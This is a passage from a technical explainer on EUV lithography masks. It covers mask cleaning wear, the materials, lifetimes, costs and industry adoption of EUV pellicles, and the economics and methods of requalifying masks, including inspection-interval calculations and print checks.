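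Feature size shifts the results in the same direction as the choice of check, because a 1 nm change in printed width is under 3% of a 36 nm line but 6% of a 16 nm line. Chemistry clearly matters too, as the hot rinse and SUSS's three liquids showed, and so does the maker of the mask. The effect of the absorber material is harder to isolate. Micron's result is consistent with low-n films being more sensitive to cleaning, but the study also used different features and a different criterion from the older ones. A fair test would put a tantalum mask and a low-n mask with the same pattern through the same cleans.

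Commercial interest probably plays some part. The highest counts come from a company that sells cleaning machines, and it chose checks that its process could pass. But the company's engineers, working with imec, also published the failure of their first recipe, and the Berkeley group had the chipmaker Intel as a partner. Micron has to print saleable chips with its masks, so it has reason to look for the features that fail first.

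The evidence indicates that a tantalum mask cleaned with a well-chosen recipe can withstand at least 15 cleans, and perhaps 30 or more, if it is used on layers no more demanding than those in the tests. Ten cleans may be too many for a low-n mask used on a critical memory layer. No published test shows a complete production mask still printing within specification after 100 full cleans.

A change of absorber would require new tests. An abstract on SemiWiki describes a study of platinum-based masks for ASML's newest scanners. The researchers went back to sulfuric acid and peroxide, at low temperature, to remove tin oxide particles. (Some of the tin in the EUV source reaches the mask.) Shining green light on the mask during cleaning removed significantly more of the particles. The researchers counted particles before and after cleaning, but these counts don't measure how much of the platinum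 film each clean removes.

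## EUV pellicles and how long they last

A pellicle keeps particles off an EUV mask, which can reduce the cleaning that wears out the ruthenium and the absorber. But the pellicle wears out quickly. Most published estimates put its life at 5,000 to 10,000 wafers, and in one test a membrane ruptured after five hours.

### What the membrane has to withstand

An EUV pellicle is typically about 20 nm thick, according to the University of Twente's *The science of breaking free standing thin films* (2022), and spans about 110 by 140 mm. Kitchen film with the same proportions would span more than 50 metres unsupported.

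The first hazard is the scanner's airlock, which pumps out the air around the mask on the way in and lets gas back in on the way out. The membrane weighs only a milligram or two, so a pressure difference of one pascal between its two sides pushes on it with about a thousand times its own weight. Atmospheric pressure is about 100,000 pascals, so the airlock has to change the pressure slowly and evenly.

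The mask then shuttles back and forth under the light. Canatu's *EUV pellicles*, a product page from a Finnish developer of carbon nanotube membranes, lists this acceleration among the causes of mechanical stress. But the membrane's own inertia is small, equivalent to a pressure difference of about 0.02 pascals at twenty times the acceleration of gravity.

Heat is a bigger problem. The membrane absorbs some of the light in each direction, and in a near-vacuum it loses heat mainly by radiating it. Raymond Maas, ASML's product manager for pellicles, put the temperature at 600 °C with a 400 W source, as reported by Shilov (2021), in *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes*. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so for the same membrane with a different source:

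new temperature = old temperature × (new power ÷ old power)^¼

A membrane that reaches 873 K (600 °C) with a 400 W source would reach about 1,100 K (825 °C) with a 1,000 W source. The strip of EUV light crosses the membrane once per field, and the membrane is so thin that it heats and cools within milliseconds. A wafer holds about 80 full fields, so printing 10,000 wafers heats and cools the membrane about 800,000 times. Simulations of fatigue from this cycling suggest that pinholes shorten a membrane's life considerably.

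Finally, the light turns the scanner's hydrogen into a plasma that attacks the membrane chemically. *Introducing the EUV CNT Pellicle*, a set of imec slides by Gallagher, Huyghebaert and colleagues, explains that thicker films are generally stronger and that extra layers can improve resistance to heat or chemicals, but both absorb more light.

### How much light a pellicle costs

The light crosses the pellicle twice, so a membrane that transmits 90% per pass leaves 81% of the light, and the scanner needs about 23% more exposure time to deliver the same dose. One of imec's nanotube prototypes transmits 97.7%, which leaves about 95% of the light and adds only 5% to the exposure time.

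Polysilicon pellicles cause a further loss. The EUV source also emits deep ultraviolet light, which polysilicon reflects towards the wafer. This light has never touched the mask's pattern, so it would expose the resist in the wrong places. Micron's Ezequiel Russell told Semiconductor Engineering that blocking it takes a special filter, the DGL membrane, which costs another 20% of throughput. If the filter removes 20% of the EUV light, the total for a 90% pellicle is:

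0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.65

The scanner would then need about 54% more exposure time. Output would fall less than proportionally, because the scanner also spends time moving and aligning wafers, but Russell considers the combination impractical for most applications.

### Polysilicon, metal silicide and carbon nanotubes

ASML developed the first commercial EUV pellicles from polysilicon about 50 nm thick. Silicon absorbs relatively little EUV light, but Lee, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2016) warned in *Introducing the EUV CNT pellicle* that polysilicon becomes fragile and wrinkles when hot. Maas said it could not withstand 600 °C.

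Metal silicides, compounds of silicon with metals such as molybdenum or zirconium, tolerate more heat. Molybdenum silicide melts at 2,030 °C, and researchers at Hanyang University in Korea made a 28 nm membrane from it that transmitted 89.33% of the light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*. But a high melting point does not guarantee a strong film. Shafikov, a doctoral researcher at Twente, found that the strength of these membranes depends on the ratio of metal to silicon and the size of the crystal grains, both of which a manufacturer can control.

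A carbon nanotube pellicle is a mesh of tiny carbon tubes. It stops particles despite the gaps between the tubes, and because so much of it is empty space, it absorbs very little light. The difficulty is that the hydrogen that cleans carbon off the mask and the mirrors also turns the tubes into methane:

C + 4 H → CH₄

ASML therefore cannot simply remove the hydrogen from the scanner. *CNT Pellicles Explained*, by an investor who writes as silentvalue, quotes the company as saying that it reduces the hydrogen pressure as far as it can, but that this "has its limits".

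Pellicle makers coat the carbon nanotubes to protect them, but the coating reduces EUV transmission. In *Characterization of CNT based pellicles for EUV lithography*, Lima, Ueda and colleagues (2022) measured 97% transmission for uncoated samples and as little as 93% for coated ones. Their best coating also doubled the scattering, but only from 0.15%, so absorption causes more of the loss. Later that year, in *High-transparency pellicles for high-power EUV lithography*, they reported 98% transmission without a coating and 95% with one.

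| Membrane | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, 2016 | 78% | 61% |
| Polysilicon, 2021 | 88% | 77% |
| Molybdenum silicide, Hanyang | 89.3% | 80% |
| Metal silicide, ASML prototype, 2021 | 90.6% | 82% |
| Nanotubes with coating, Lima and colleagues | 93–95% | 86–90% |
| Nanotubes, imec prototype | 97.7% | 95% |

The coating removes much of the nanotubes' advantage in transmission. The best metal silicide now transmits about 92% of the light in one pass, or 85% in two, almost as much as the least transparent coated nanotube sample.

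Engineers still know little about how nanotube pellicles age. Holland High Tech, a Dutch research programme, is funding a project on them until the end of 2026 because their mechanical properties and chemical stability are "currently poorly understood". *Multilayered EUV pellicle* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes 5,000 wafers at over 90% transmission as a challenging target for a thin film, and proposes a stack of several films.

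The source power that pellicles must withstand is also rising. *Development and performance of high-power EUV pellicles for HVM* (Purwar, Kim and colleagues, 2023) sets requirements for a 600 W source. *Towards a 1000W-compatible EUV pellicle* (van de Kerkhof, 2024) presents both silicon-based composites and nanotubes for 1,000 W. The conference volume *Optical and EUV Nanolithography XXXIX* (van Lare and Mochi, 2026) includes the first demonstration of a 1,000 W source, along with a study of beryllium membranes.

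### Hours in a test and wafers in a fab

Chen summarises the lifetime tests that the Korean pellicle maker S&S Tech published in 2025 for a 400 W source. The transmission of a metal silicide pellicle fell from 92% to 90% in four hours, and the membrane ruptured after five. A nanotube pellicle with a special surface treatment and coating lasted 13 hours in scanner conditions. Hydrogen radicals had begun to degrade nanotubes after three hours.

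The drop in transmission matters even before the membrane ruptures. The share of light that gets through both passes falls from 84.6% to 81%, a loss of about 4%. By the earlier rough estimate of 0.1 nm per 1% change in dose, this would change the width of a 16 nm line by 0.4 nm, half of a 5% tolerance. The scanner can compensate if the whole membrane darkens evenly.

How many wafers these hours represent depends on what an hour of exposure means. If it means an hour of production at 160 wafers per hour, five hours is 800 wafers and 13 hours is 2,080. But a test beam may shine continuously on one spot, whereas in a scanner each spot is dark most of the time. A 400 W scanner puts about 7.2 W/cm² on the strip it illuminates, so five hours of continuous light at that intensity would deliver 130 kJ/cm². At the 6.4 kJ/cm² per thousand wafers that Stortelder and colleagues used for masks, this dose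 equals about 20,000 wafers.

Most reports from the industry fall between these two conversions. Russell said that nanotube pellicles last for fewer than 10,000 wafers, and silentvalue cites a late-2025 paper linked to ASML that suggests about 5,000. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, said that a fab might have to replace a pellicle once a week. TSMC reportedly faced replacing pellicles every three or four days (Chen, 2025, *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles*). The table converts days to wafers at 1,500 wafers a day, assuming the scanner prints with one mask throughout.

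| Source of the figure | Stated life | Approximate wafers |
|---|---|---|
| S&S Tech, metal silicide | 5 hours | 800 in production, or 20,000 by dose |
| S&S Tech, coated nanotubes | 13 hours | 2,080 in production, or 53,000 by dose |
| ASML-linked paper, nanotubes | 5,000 exposures | 5,000 |
| Russell, nanotubes | Fewer than 10,000 wafers | Fewer than 10,000 |
| TSMC, as reported | 3–4 days | 4,500–6,000 |
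| Fujimura | About a week | 10,500 |

The daily rate is also uncertain. Silentvalue estimates that an EUV scanner processed about 3,000 wafers a day in 2022 and processes closer to 4,000 now. At 3,000 a day, TSMC's three or four days would be 9,000 to 12,000 wafers. Scanners normally switch between masks, so a pellicle that lasts 5,000 wafers could stay in service for weeks.

Differences in source power probably explain some of the remaining spread in reported lifetimes. TSMC reported in 2023 that pellicle life had become a problem as its scanners moved up to 400 W, so lifetimes from older 250 W machines may overstate how long pellicles last in newer ones. Fabs also have good reason to replace a pellicle well before they expect it to break, so replacement intervals are shorter than lifetimes measured by testing to destruction.

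TSMC claims that its own pellicles last four times as long as commercial ones, with 4.5 times the output and one-eightieth of the defects (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). If the commercial pellicles lasted 5,000 wafers, TSMC's would last 20,000. The company did not disclose how it achieved this, and the comparison is hard to check without knowing which commercial pellicle TSMC used as the baseline.

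### Ruptures and replacements

A membrane under tension seldom tears neatly. Russell said that when a nanotube pellicle fails, it shatters "into a million pieces inside the scanner". That number is realistic, because a membrane of this size would make about 1.5 million flakes a tenth of a millimetre across. Canatu's *How carbon nanotubes can transform the semiconductor industry* says instead that it is metal silicide pellicles that shatter like glass, but Canatu sells the competing nanotube pellicles.

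A single flake of that size on the mask would spoil a patch 25 µm wide in every field. Flakes can also land on the scanner's mirrors, which are much harder to replace than a mask. The fab has to stop the scanner and clean it, which delays every product waiting for it. One rupture can therefore cost far more than the pellicle and the mask together.

Planned replacement avoids this but, as on a 193 nm mask, can leave particles underneath the new membrane. The Korean supplier FST was still trying to solve a problem with particles from the frame when Samsung tested its prototype in 2025, according to SemiWiki. Fujimura said that a fab has to inspect the mask after every replacement for this reason, and that the inspection is costly and slow. (Some membranes let inspection light through, so the new pellicle can stay on.)

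Christopher Progler of Photronics said that each EUV mask supplier uses its own pellicle design and mounting method, which makes it harder for the technology to mature.

EUV pellicles are also expensive. TrendForce's *Samsung Accelerates Taylor Fab Ramp-Up, Domestic EUV Pellicles Reportedly Enter U.S. Line* (2026) gives an estimate of over 60 million won (about $42,000) each, compared with at most about 1 million won for a conventional pellicle. Spread over 5,000 wafers, that is $8.40 per exposure. Silentvalue assumes 25 EUV layers for a 2 nm logic chip, so using pellicles for all of them would cost $210 per finished wafer. Other price estimates range from just over $10,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars per pellicle.

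### Why memory and processor makers choose differently

Whether a pellicle is worth its cost depends largely on how many chips share the mask. A particle can ruin all the output of a single-chip mask, but only 4% of the output of a mask with 25 chips, the example in Shilov's 2021 article.

The number of EUV layers makes this difference much larger. Suppose that one damaging particle lands on each mask every 20,000 wafers, the rate that Micron assumed, according to Chen. Suppose also that the fab prints 1,000 wafers before it notices. With one chip per field, each layer then ruins 5% of the chips. Over 25 layers, the share that survives is:

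0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%

With 25 chips per field, each layer ruins only 0.2% of the chips, and 95% survive all the layers. Memory chips also have fewer EUV layers, five to eight by silentvalue's estimate. With six layers, almost 99% would survive even without the chips' spare cells. A pellicle would block a fifth or more of Micron's light to prevent a loss of about 1% of the chips, so it makes sense for Micron not to use one.

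The maker of a large processor could also go without a pellicle if it checked its wafers more often. If it found every particle within 100 wafers, about 88% of the chips would survive in this example. But the checks take time and money, and for an expensive processor, losing the other 12% could still justify a pellicle. Chen also links the low yields reported for some EUV processes to the lack of pellicles. That may be part of the explanation, but new processes have low yields for many other reasons.

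More powerful sources make it easier to spare the light that a pellicle absorbs, but they also heat the membrane more and shorten its life.

### Adoption by late 2026

TSMC's use of pellicles is the hardest to establish. TrendForce cites a Korean report that the company began introducing metal silicide pellicles from Japan's Mitsui Chemicals in 2019. That date looks too early, because Shilov's 2021 article describes ASML's metal silicide pellicles as prototypes and says Mitsui was only about to begin volume sales of polysilicon ones. According to Chen, TSMC said in 2023 that it had just completed its pellicle infrastructure and was not yet using it in production. The performance figures TSMC presented a year later suggest that it had begun using pellicles on at least some masks while still printing without them on others.

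TSMC has since made larger plans. In *TSMC turns legacy fabs into EUV pellicle powerhouse*, published by the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, Chen and Li reported that the company would convert old factories to make pellicles. SemiWiki identifies the site as Fab 3 in Hsinchu and says that TSMC plans to validate nanotube membranes as it ramps up its N2 and A16 processes. According to Wccftech's *TSMC to use photomask pellicles instead of High-NA EUV machines*, the plan also covers the 1.4 nm and 1 nm generations. Pellicles cannot sharpen an image, so using them instead of High-NA machines would make sense if TSMC intends to split fine layers over several exposures, each with its own mask to protect.

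Samsung had not used EUV pellicles as of September 2025, according to SemiWiki. In January 2026, TrendForce reported that Samsung had ordered 25 billion won of pellicle-handling equipment from FST for its new fab in Taylor, Texas, which is due to make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Taylor, Texas fab could herald a breakthrough for the chipmaker* says that Taylor would be Samsung's first fab to use EUV pellicles and that it would start with metal silicide ones. Samsung had not confirmed this. The fab was due to begin production in the second half of 2026, but the equipment order does not show that it is already using pellicles.

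The public evidence on Intel is mostly about why it would use pellicles. Shilov wrote in 2021 that the company tends to put a single large chip on each mask, which gives it more reason than most to use them. Intel doesn't seem to have said recently how many of its EUV layers have pellicles. Among the large EUV users, Micron has been the clearest about its choice. Russell said he knew of nobody using nanotube pellicles in high-volume production.

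Suppliers are still investing in nanotube pellicles. Imec and Mitsui aimed to bring them to commercial production in 2025 or 2026, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Imec and Mitsui Partner on Key EUV Lithography Component*. Mitsui planned to finish a plant for 5,000 pellicles a year by December 2025, the Japanese trade publication AEI reported. FST received a commercial production licence from Canatu in October 2025 and has since ordered another reactor for delivery in 2027, according to Ojanperä, in *Canatu haluaa kasvaa 300 miljoonan euron tuotebisnekseksi*. Another Japanese supplier, Lintec, was still developing a mass-production method in May 2026, TrendForce reported.

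Demand could grow quickly if large fabs adopt pellicles on every EUV layer. Silentvalue estimates that the Taylor fab would use about 2,000 a year, based on 50,000 wafers a month, 25 EUV layers and a pellicle life of 7,500 exposures. That is two fifths of the planned output of Mitsui's plant. Silentvalue stands to gain if Canatu succeeds, and its assumption that every layer would have a pellicle is generous.

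### Pellicle life and mask life

When a pellicle reaches the end of its life, the fab replaces it and keeps the mask. If each pellicle lasts 5,000 wafers, a mask that prints 100,000 wafers would use 20 pellicles.

A short-lived pellicle could still shorten the life of the mask it protects if replacing it means cleaning the mask. If a fab can replace the pellicle without washing the mask, the mask avoids most of the wear described in the cleaning tests, but Chen expects pellicle life to determine how often fabs clean their masks. Suppose every replacement requires a wet clean and the mask can withstand ten cleans. If each pellicle lasts 5,000 wafers, the mask would print 55,000 wafers. A bare mask with the same limit, cleaned every 20,000 wafers, would print 220,000.

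A pellicle may also interfere with cleaning inside the scanner. Chen cites Samsung's warning that the membrane can impede the hydrogen that removes contamination from the mask. A mask with a pellicle would then collect fewer particles but might keep more carbon on its surface.

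## Requalification: deciding when a mask may keep printing

With or without a pellicle, a mask can go bad between batches of wafers without anyone at the scanner noticing. Reynolds (2004), in *Techniques for Evaluating Reticle Inspection Equipment for 130 nm Lithography and Beyond*, warned that an undetected defect can damage hundreds or thousands of wafers and cost millions of dollars. Requalification limits that loss, but each check temporarily takes the mask or the scanner out of production, so a fab has to work out how often checking is worthwhile.

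### From trigger to decision

A mask gets routine checks after a set number of wafers or days. It also needs requalification when it returns from cleaning, or when a yield alarm shows that chips at the same position in every field have started to fail. The yield alarm is the most expensive trigger because the bad wafers already exist.

In *Open issues in mask technology as EUV enters high volume manufacturing*, Preil and Westphal (2019) expected fabs also to count how often an EUV mask enters and leaves the scanner and how long it sits in storage. Measurements in the ASML slides *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners* suggest why the number of loads matters. Electrons from the plasma charge the back of the mask. This charge produces about 3 volts while the mask is on its clamp but about 600 volts as the mask moves away, and a charged mask attracts particles. ASML found that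 leaving the EUV light on during unloading let the plasma neutralise the charge, which cut the voltage from 650 to 35 volts.

Fabs usually inspect 193 nm masks directly. A mask shop can compare the pattern with the design data, but a fab often doesn't have those data. It can instead compare neighbouring chips on the same mask, unless the mask holds only one chip. In Semiconductor Digest, two managers from the inspection company KLA-Tencor (now KLA) describe STARlight, a method the company introduced in 1995 for this situation. It takes one image with light passing through the mask and another with light reflected from it. Chrome is dark in the first image and bright in the second, and clear quartz is the reverse, so a spot that is dark in both is probably dirt. Newer machines also map the brightness of the whole mask, which can reveal a thin film or a drift in CD that leaves no individual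 spots.

A fab has to find out what an inspection machine can detect on real masks before buying it. In *Best-practice evaluation-methods for wafer-fab photomask-requalification inspection tools*, Cho, Mungmode and colleagues (2014) compared two machines on production masks, a mask with deliberate defects and a mask sprayed with silicon nitride particles.

An inspection can flag hundreds of spots, most of them harmless. Engineers sort them into false alarms, dirt and pattern damage, and estimate which would print. A spot commonly counts as printing if it changes the printed size of a nearby feature by at least 10%, according to *EUV mask defectivity*, a review by imec researcher Jonckheere (2017). For doubtful spots, engineers can simulate the print in software instead of using the microscope that imitates the scanner.

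The fab releases a mask if no defect would print. It normally sends the mask for cleaning if dirt would print, and may send it for repair if absorber is missing or surplus. It retires the mask if the damage is beyond repair or the process window has become too small. In borderline cases, it can release the mask and bring forward the next check.

Cleaning wears the pattern, so it is a mistake to clean a mask because of a particle that would never print. *Imaging effects of particles on the surface of EUV mask and wafer* (Semaan, Bottiglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to find which particle sizes matter for dense lines and contact holes, partly to avoid unnecessary cleans. Cleaning can also make later repairs harder. When a repair tool etches away surplus absorber, the etch has to stop at the ruthenium underneath, and Jonckheere reports that this became more difficult at imec on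 repeatedly cleaned masks.

### Why masks wait

Sorting the flagged spots is one of the main causes of delay. If an engineer spends 30 seconds on each of 300 spots, the review takes two and a half hours. At some fabs, the inspection machine stood idle during the review. Tired reviewers may also pass a defect that matters. One fab making 20 nm chips therefore introduced software that simulates how each spot would print, and its engineers checked the simulations against printed wafers and results from the microscope that imitates the scanner.

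Meanwhile, wafers that need the mask may have to wait. A duplicate mask can keep them moving, but no two masks are identical, and on a critical layer the duplicate can use up much of the process window. Cleaning adds delay, which some fabs have shortened by cleaning masks in house.

### Samek's model and the effect of haze

In the 1990s, IBM and KLA-Tencor treated the inspection schedule as a statistical problem. Tomlinson, Samek and colleagues analysed how long masks lasted before they failed, and combined this with product and cost data in a model that calculated the cost of different inspection strategies (*Cost effective reticle quality management strategies in wafer fabs*, 1999). A fab could use the model to decide how many inspection machines to buy, or how to divide its existing machines' time among its masks.

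Haze soon made the model out of date. In *Progressiveness Kills Quality*, Jaehnert, Uhlig and colleagues (2005), engineers from the chipmaker Infineon and KLA-Tencor, explain that growing defects were much less prominent in 1999. The original data, which engineers had collected by hand, also covered only about 40 masks. In *A reticle quality management strategy in wafer fabs*, Bhattacharyya, Son and colleagues (2004) built a new model with data from an advanced memory fab. A companion study used a large volume of data from a logic fab.

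Haze and particles call for different inspection schedules. A fixed interval makes sense for particles because one can land at any time, and a mask that has printed 10,000 wafers without picking one up is as likely to get one as a new mask. The risk from haze is low after a clean and rises with exposure, so a fab that uses a fixed interval inspects for haze too often at first and too seldom later.

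But haze grows gradually, which gives the fab some warning. If a crystal needs 3,000 wafers to grow from the smallest detectable size to one that harms the print, a fab that inspects every 2,000 wafers should catch it in time. This works only if the inspection can detect defects that do not yet print, which is why Jaehnert and colleagues insist on high-resolution inspection of the mask itself. A particle that is already large enough to harm the print when it lands gives no such warning, so the fab can only limit how many wafers it spoils.

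### A rule for the interval

For particles, a simple calculation gives the best inspection interval. Let C be the cost of one inspection, c the loss on each bad wafer, r the number of damaging particles that land on the mask per wafer printed, and n the number of wafers between inspections.

The fab pays C once every n wafers, or C/n per wafer. The chance that a particle lands during an interval is about r × n, as long as that is small. On average it lands halfway through, so the fab prints n/2 bad wafers before the next inspection finds it. The expected loss per interval is r × n × c × n/2, and dividing by n gives the loss per wafer. The total is:

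cost per wafer = C/n + r × c × n/2

As n grows, the inspection cost falls and the expected loss rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

n = √(2C/(r × c))

If an inspection costs as much as 20 bad wafers (C = 20c) and one damaging particle lands every 20,000 wafers, the best interval is √800,000, or about 900 wafers. Inspections and bad wafers each cost about 2.2% of c per wafer printed, 4.5% in total. These inputs are illustrative, since fabs seldom publish their costs, but the result is not very sensitive to them. Waiting twice as long between inspections raises the total by only a quarter.

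The loss c depends heavily on how many chips share the field. With 25 small chips instead of one large one, c is 25 times smaller and the best interval is five times longer, about 4,500 wafers. A fab can also reduce c by catching the defect before etching the wafers, while it can still strip the resist and print them again.

Slow results add a cost that a shorter interval can't remove. If the fab prints another 500 wafers with the mask while it waits for a result, each particle spoils 500 more wafers. In the example, that adds 2.5% of c per wafer, more than half of the original total.

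Chen suggests that fabs using EUV masks without pellicles might have to check about every 100 wafers, citing *Advanced particle contamination control in EUV scanners* (van de Kerkhof, van Empel and colleagues, 2019). With one particle every 10,000 wafers, the formula gives an interval of 100 only if an inspection costs half as much as a bad wafer. That cost is plausible for a quick look at a product wafer, but not for taking the mask out of the scanner and examining it for hours.

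### How often particles land on EUV masks

The value of r has changed a great deal as EUV scanners have improved. ASML measures it by inspecting a wafer, printing more wafers with the same mask and inspecting again. In the example on its slides, the first inspection finds 74 defects and the second, 750 wafers later, finds three more, which is a rate of 40 adders per 10,000 wafers.

Small counts like this leave a wide margin of error. If particles land at random, three adders in 750 wafers are compatible with any rate from about 8 to 117 per 10,000. Even a run of 10,000 wafers with no adders does not rule out a rate as high as three per 10,000 at 95% confidence. Each point on ASML's progress chart represents between 1,000 and 10,000 wafers, so only a series of good results can show that a scanner meets a target of less than one per 10,000.

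According to Chen, the Korean memory maker SK hynix reported as many as one adder a day in 2015. In 2016 ASML began running its own tests with the EUV light on and counted more than 100 times as many particles, because the plasma loosens them from surfaces. *Source performance metrics for EUV mask inspection*, a set of KLA slides by Juschkin, Wack and Westphal (2020), gives the 2016 level as 120 per 10,000 wafers. By early 2019, after ASML had improved the gas flows, the cleanliness of parts and the control of static charge, its scanners were approaching the target of one per 10,000. Chen cites Micron's 2025 assumption of one per 20,000.

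The table applies the formula to these rates, again assuming that an inspection costs as much as 20 wafers with no good chips. It counts one day as 1,500 wafers.

| Adder rate | Best interval, one large chip per field | Best interval, 25 chips per field |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, 2015: up to one a day | 240 wafers | 1,200 wafers |
| ASML's target: one per 10,000 wafers | 630 wafers | 3,200 wafers |
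| Micron's assumption, 2025: one per 20,000 wafers | 890 wafers | 4,500 wafers |

The three rates aren't strictly comparable because SK hynix reported a high value from an early scanner, ASML set a goal, and Micron chose a planning figure. Jonckheere noted in 2017 that scanners in production typically picked up more particles than ASML's data suggested. He reported that ASML had achieved one adder per 10,000 reticle loads, but ASML's slides count wafers. The difference matters because 10,000 loads would be 250,000 wafers at 25 wafers per load. The slides are the better source for ASML's own target.

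Engineers normally count adders on a test mask covered with fine, equal lines and spaces, where almost any particle in a gap will show. On a product mask, some particles land on the absorber or in open areas and do no harm, so the rate of damaging particles should be lower.

### The print check developed by KLA and imec

When chipmakers were preparing to use EUV in production, no commercial machine could inspect a patterned mask with EUV light. The leading pellicle of the time blocked the 193 nm light that existing machines used, so a fab would have had to remove the pellicle to inspect the mask. *EUV reticle print verification with advanced broadband optical wafer inspection* (Sanapala, Cross and colleagues, 2017) describes the print check that KLA-Tencor and imec developed in response.

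The researchers designed a mask with lines that print 22 nm wide and added deliberate defects of four types in many sizes. After printing wafers on an ASML scanner and developing the resist, they scanned the wafers with KLA's 3905, an optical inspection machine. Software then picked out the defects that repeated at the same position in different fields. Finally, the researchers used an electron microscope to check the known defect positions in several fields and establish which defects had printed, since a defect that had not printed would not count as a miss.

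Large defects printed in every field, but some smaller ones, which engineers call soft repeaters, appeared in only 11% of the fields checked under the microscope. An engineer who looks at only one or two fields could easily miss a soft repeater or mistake it for a random flaw. Sanapala and colleagues recommend scanning the whole wafer because a defect that prints in 11% of fields should appear about nine times on a wafer with 80 fields.

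The method worked well with a conventional resist. With a metal-oxide resist, the optical signal from the defects was barely stronger than the background, and the signal-to-noise ratio for one defect 38 nm across on the wafer was only 1.2. Simulations suggested that replacing the layer under the resist with 90 nm of oxide would help. This change raised the ratio to 4.2 and increased the capture rate by up to nine times. For the largest defects of one type, the machine went from catching fewer than half of the printed copies to catching all of them.

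The new layer also helped the machine detect unintended defects. It flagged 29 repeating positions with the old layer and 50 with the new one. A few of the extra 21 may have printed only because the wafer was different, but Sanapala and colleagues attribute most of the increase to small defects that the old layer's weaker signal had hidden. In production, a fab would track the number of repeating positions and suspect contamination when it rises by more than chance would explain.

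A fab can't change the films on a product wafer just to make defects easier to see, so to get the full benefit it has to print special test wafers, which takes scanner time. A 2007 KLA-Tencor study by Bhattacharyya, Sutherland and colleagues, *A Cost Model Comparing the Economics of Reticle Requalification Methods*, examined the same trade-off for 193 nm masks. It compared direct inspection with print checks, including their effect on how quickly wafers get through lithography.

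A missed detection is expensive because the mask keeps printing bad wafers until at least the next check. If each check has an independent 50% chance of catching a particle, the fab prints an average of 1.5 × n bad wafers instead of n/2. In the earlier example, this shortens the best interval from about 900 wafers to about 520. If the inspection method cannot detect a particular defect, checking more often does not help.

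### What print checks miss

The advantage of a print check is that the mask stays in the scanner. Each wafer shows what the mask printed at the time, so if a later wafer has an extra repeating defect, a particle must have landed on the mask between the two exposures. On one of its early scanners, imec could even tell that a particle had landed halfway through a wafer, because the defect was missing from the first fields but appeared in every later field and on all the following wafers.

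The disadvantage is sensitivity. Jonckheere estimated that optical wafer inspection reliably finds particles of about 70 nm or more on the mask, while particles of about 20 nm can already change the printed CD by 10%. ASML's slides put the damage threshold for 7 nm chips at about 52 nm. These figures look inconsistent, but an approximation from Juschkin and colleagues suggests that they describe different amounts of damage. For a small absorbing defect among lines that print 16 nm wide:

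change in CD ÷ CD ≈ (defect size on the mask ÷ 64 nm)²

A 20 nm defect changes the CD by about 10%, and a 52 nm defect by about 66%, which would ruin many features. At 64 nm, the change equals the line width, so the defect would bridge the gap to the next line. Optical wafer inspection is good at finding bridges, so it can catch most of the particles that make chips fail outright and still miss many that push features out of specification.

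Sparse patterns make the problem worse, because a particle must be even larger to show up in them. A particle on a broad area of absorber does not print at all, but it may later move to a place where it does. Electron-beam inspection of the wafer can resolve smaller defects but takes much longer.

### 193 nm and EUV inspection of the mask

The pattern is four times larger on the mask than on the wafer, which makes direct inspection of the mask easier. Jonckheere expected 193 nm inspection machines to cover the range from 20 to 70 nm. They can also find particles that do not yet print. But the mask has to leave the scanner, and the inspection machine can contaminate it. Juschkin and colleagues report that KLA's Teron 640e adds less than 0.1 particles per pass.

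That limit is high compared with the rate at which the scanner adds particles. At one adder per 20,000 wafers, a mask picks up an average of 0.045 particles in 900 wafers. If a fab inspected the mask every 900 wafers and the inspection machine added particles at its limit of 0.1 per pass, inspection would add more particles than the scanner. The scanner would add more only if the fab waited more than 2,000 wafers between inspections. The inspection machine's actual rate may be well below the limit, and the particles from the two sources may differ in size, but the comparison is a good reason to use print checks for frequent monitoring and inspect the mask itself less often.

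Direct inspection can also miss defects. Semiconductor Digest describes a mask for a 90 nm process at Motorola that had passed the mask shop's most sensitive comparison of neighbouring chips. Wafers printed with the mask showed two defects in every field and a third defect in only some fields. Another inspection of the mask then found none of the three.

Inspection with EUV light comes closer to how the scanner images the mask. Light at 193 nm responds mostly to the surface of an EUV mask, while EUV light also penetrates the mirror. Yoo, Dawes and colleagues (2026), from Intel and the software company Synopsys, show a defect buried in the mirror that pinches the printed feature. It is invisible in an electron microscope image but clear under EUV inspection. Engineers cannot remove such a defect, but they can trim the absorber beside it so that the area reflects more light.

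| | Print check | 193 nm mask inspection | EUV mask inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask has to leave the scanner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small particles in dense patterns | Misses many below about 70 nm | Can find many of them | Can find those that affect the image |
| Defects buried in the mirror | Finds those that print clearly | Can miss them | Finds them |
| Works with the pellicle on | Yes | Only if the pellicle transmits 193 nm light | Yes |

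EUV inspection was slow to arrive because the machines are hard to build. Juschkin and colleagues calculated that a machine has to examine 20 to 30 trillion pixels in a few hours and collect more than 1,000 photons from each. This requires a small, very bright source, but if a single pulse delivers more than about 10 mJ/cm², the heat can start to damage the mask's mirror. They wanted 25 inspections to change the mirror's reflectivity by less than 0.1%. The total dose from an inspection, which starts at about 1 J/cm², is less of a concern because printing one wafer gives the mask roughly 6 J/cm². The machine also has to keep debris from the source's plasma away from the mask.

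The Japanese company Lasertec announced a commercial EUV inspection machine for patterned masks in 2019, while KLA has continued to improve its 193 nm machines. *Reticle qualification and re-qualification for EUV production today and in the future* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination of direct inspection and print checks for fabs. KLA now sells the Teron SL670e for masks used in 7 and 5 nm logic production and the SL670e XP for 5 and 3 nm, and markets them together with its print check. KLA profits from selling both inspection machines and print checks, but combining the two methods is technically sound because each misses some defects.

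Better machines also find more spots that somebody has to judge. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, Harry Levinson calls inspection and repair the biggest technical bottleneck in making masks. Germain Fenger of Synopsys says the industry needs a way to tell which of the many detected defects will affect the wafer. Fabs face the same problem each time they requalify a mask.

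### The records that requalification leaves

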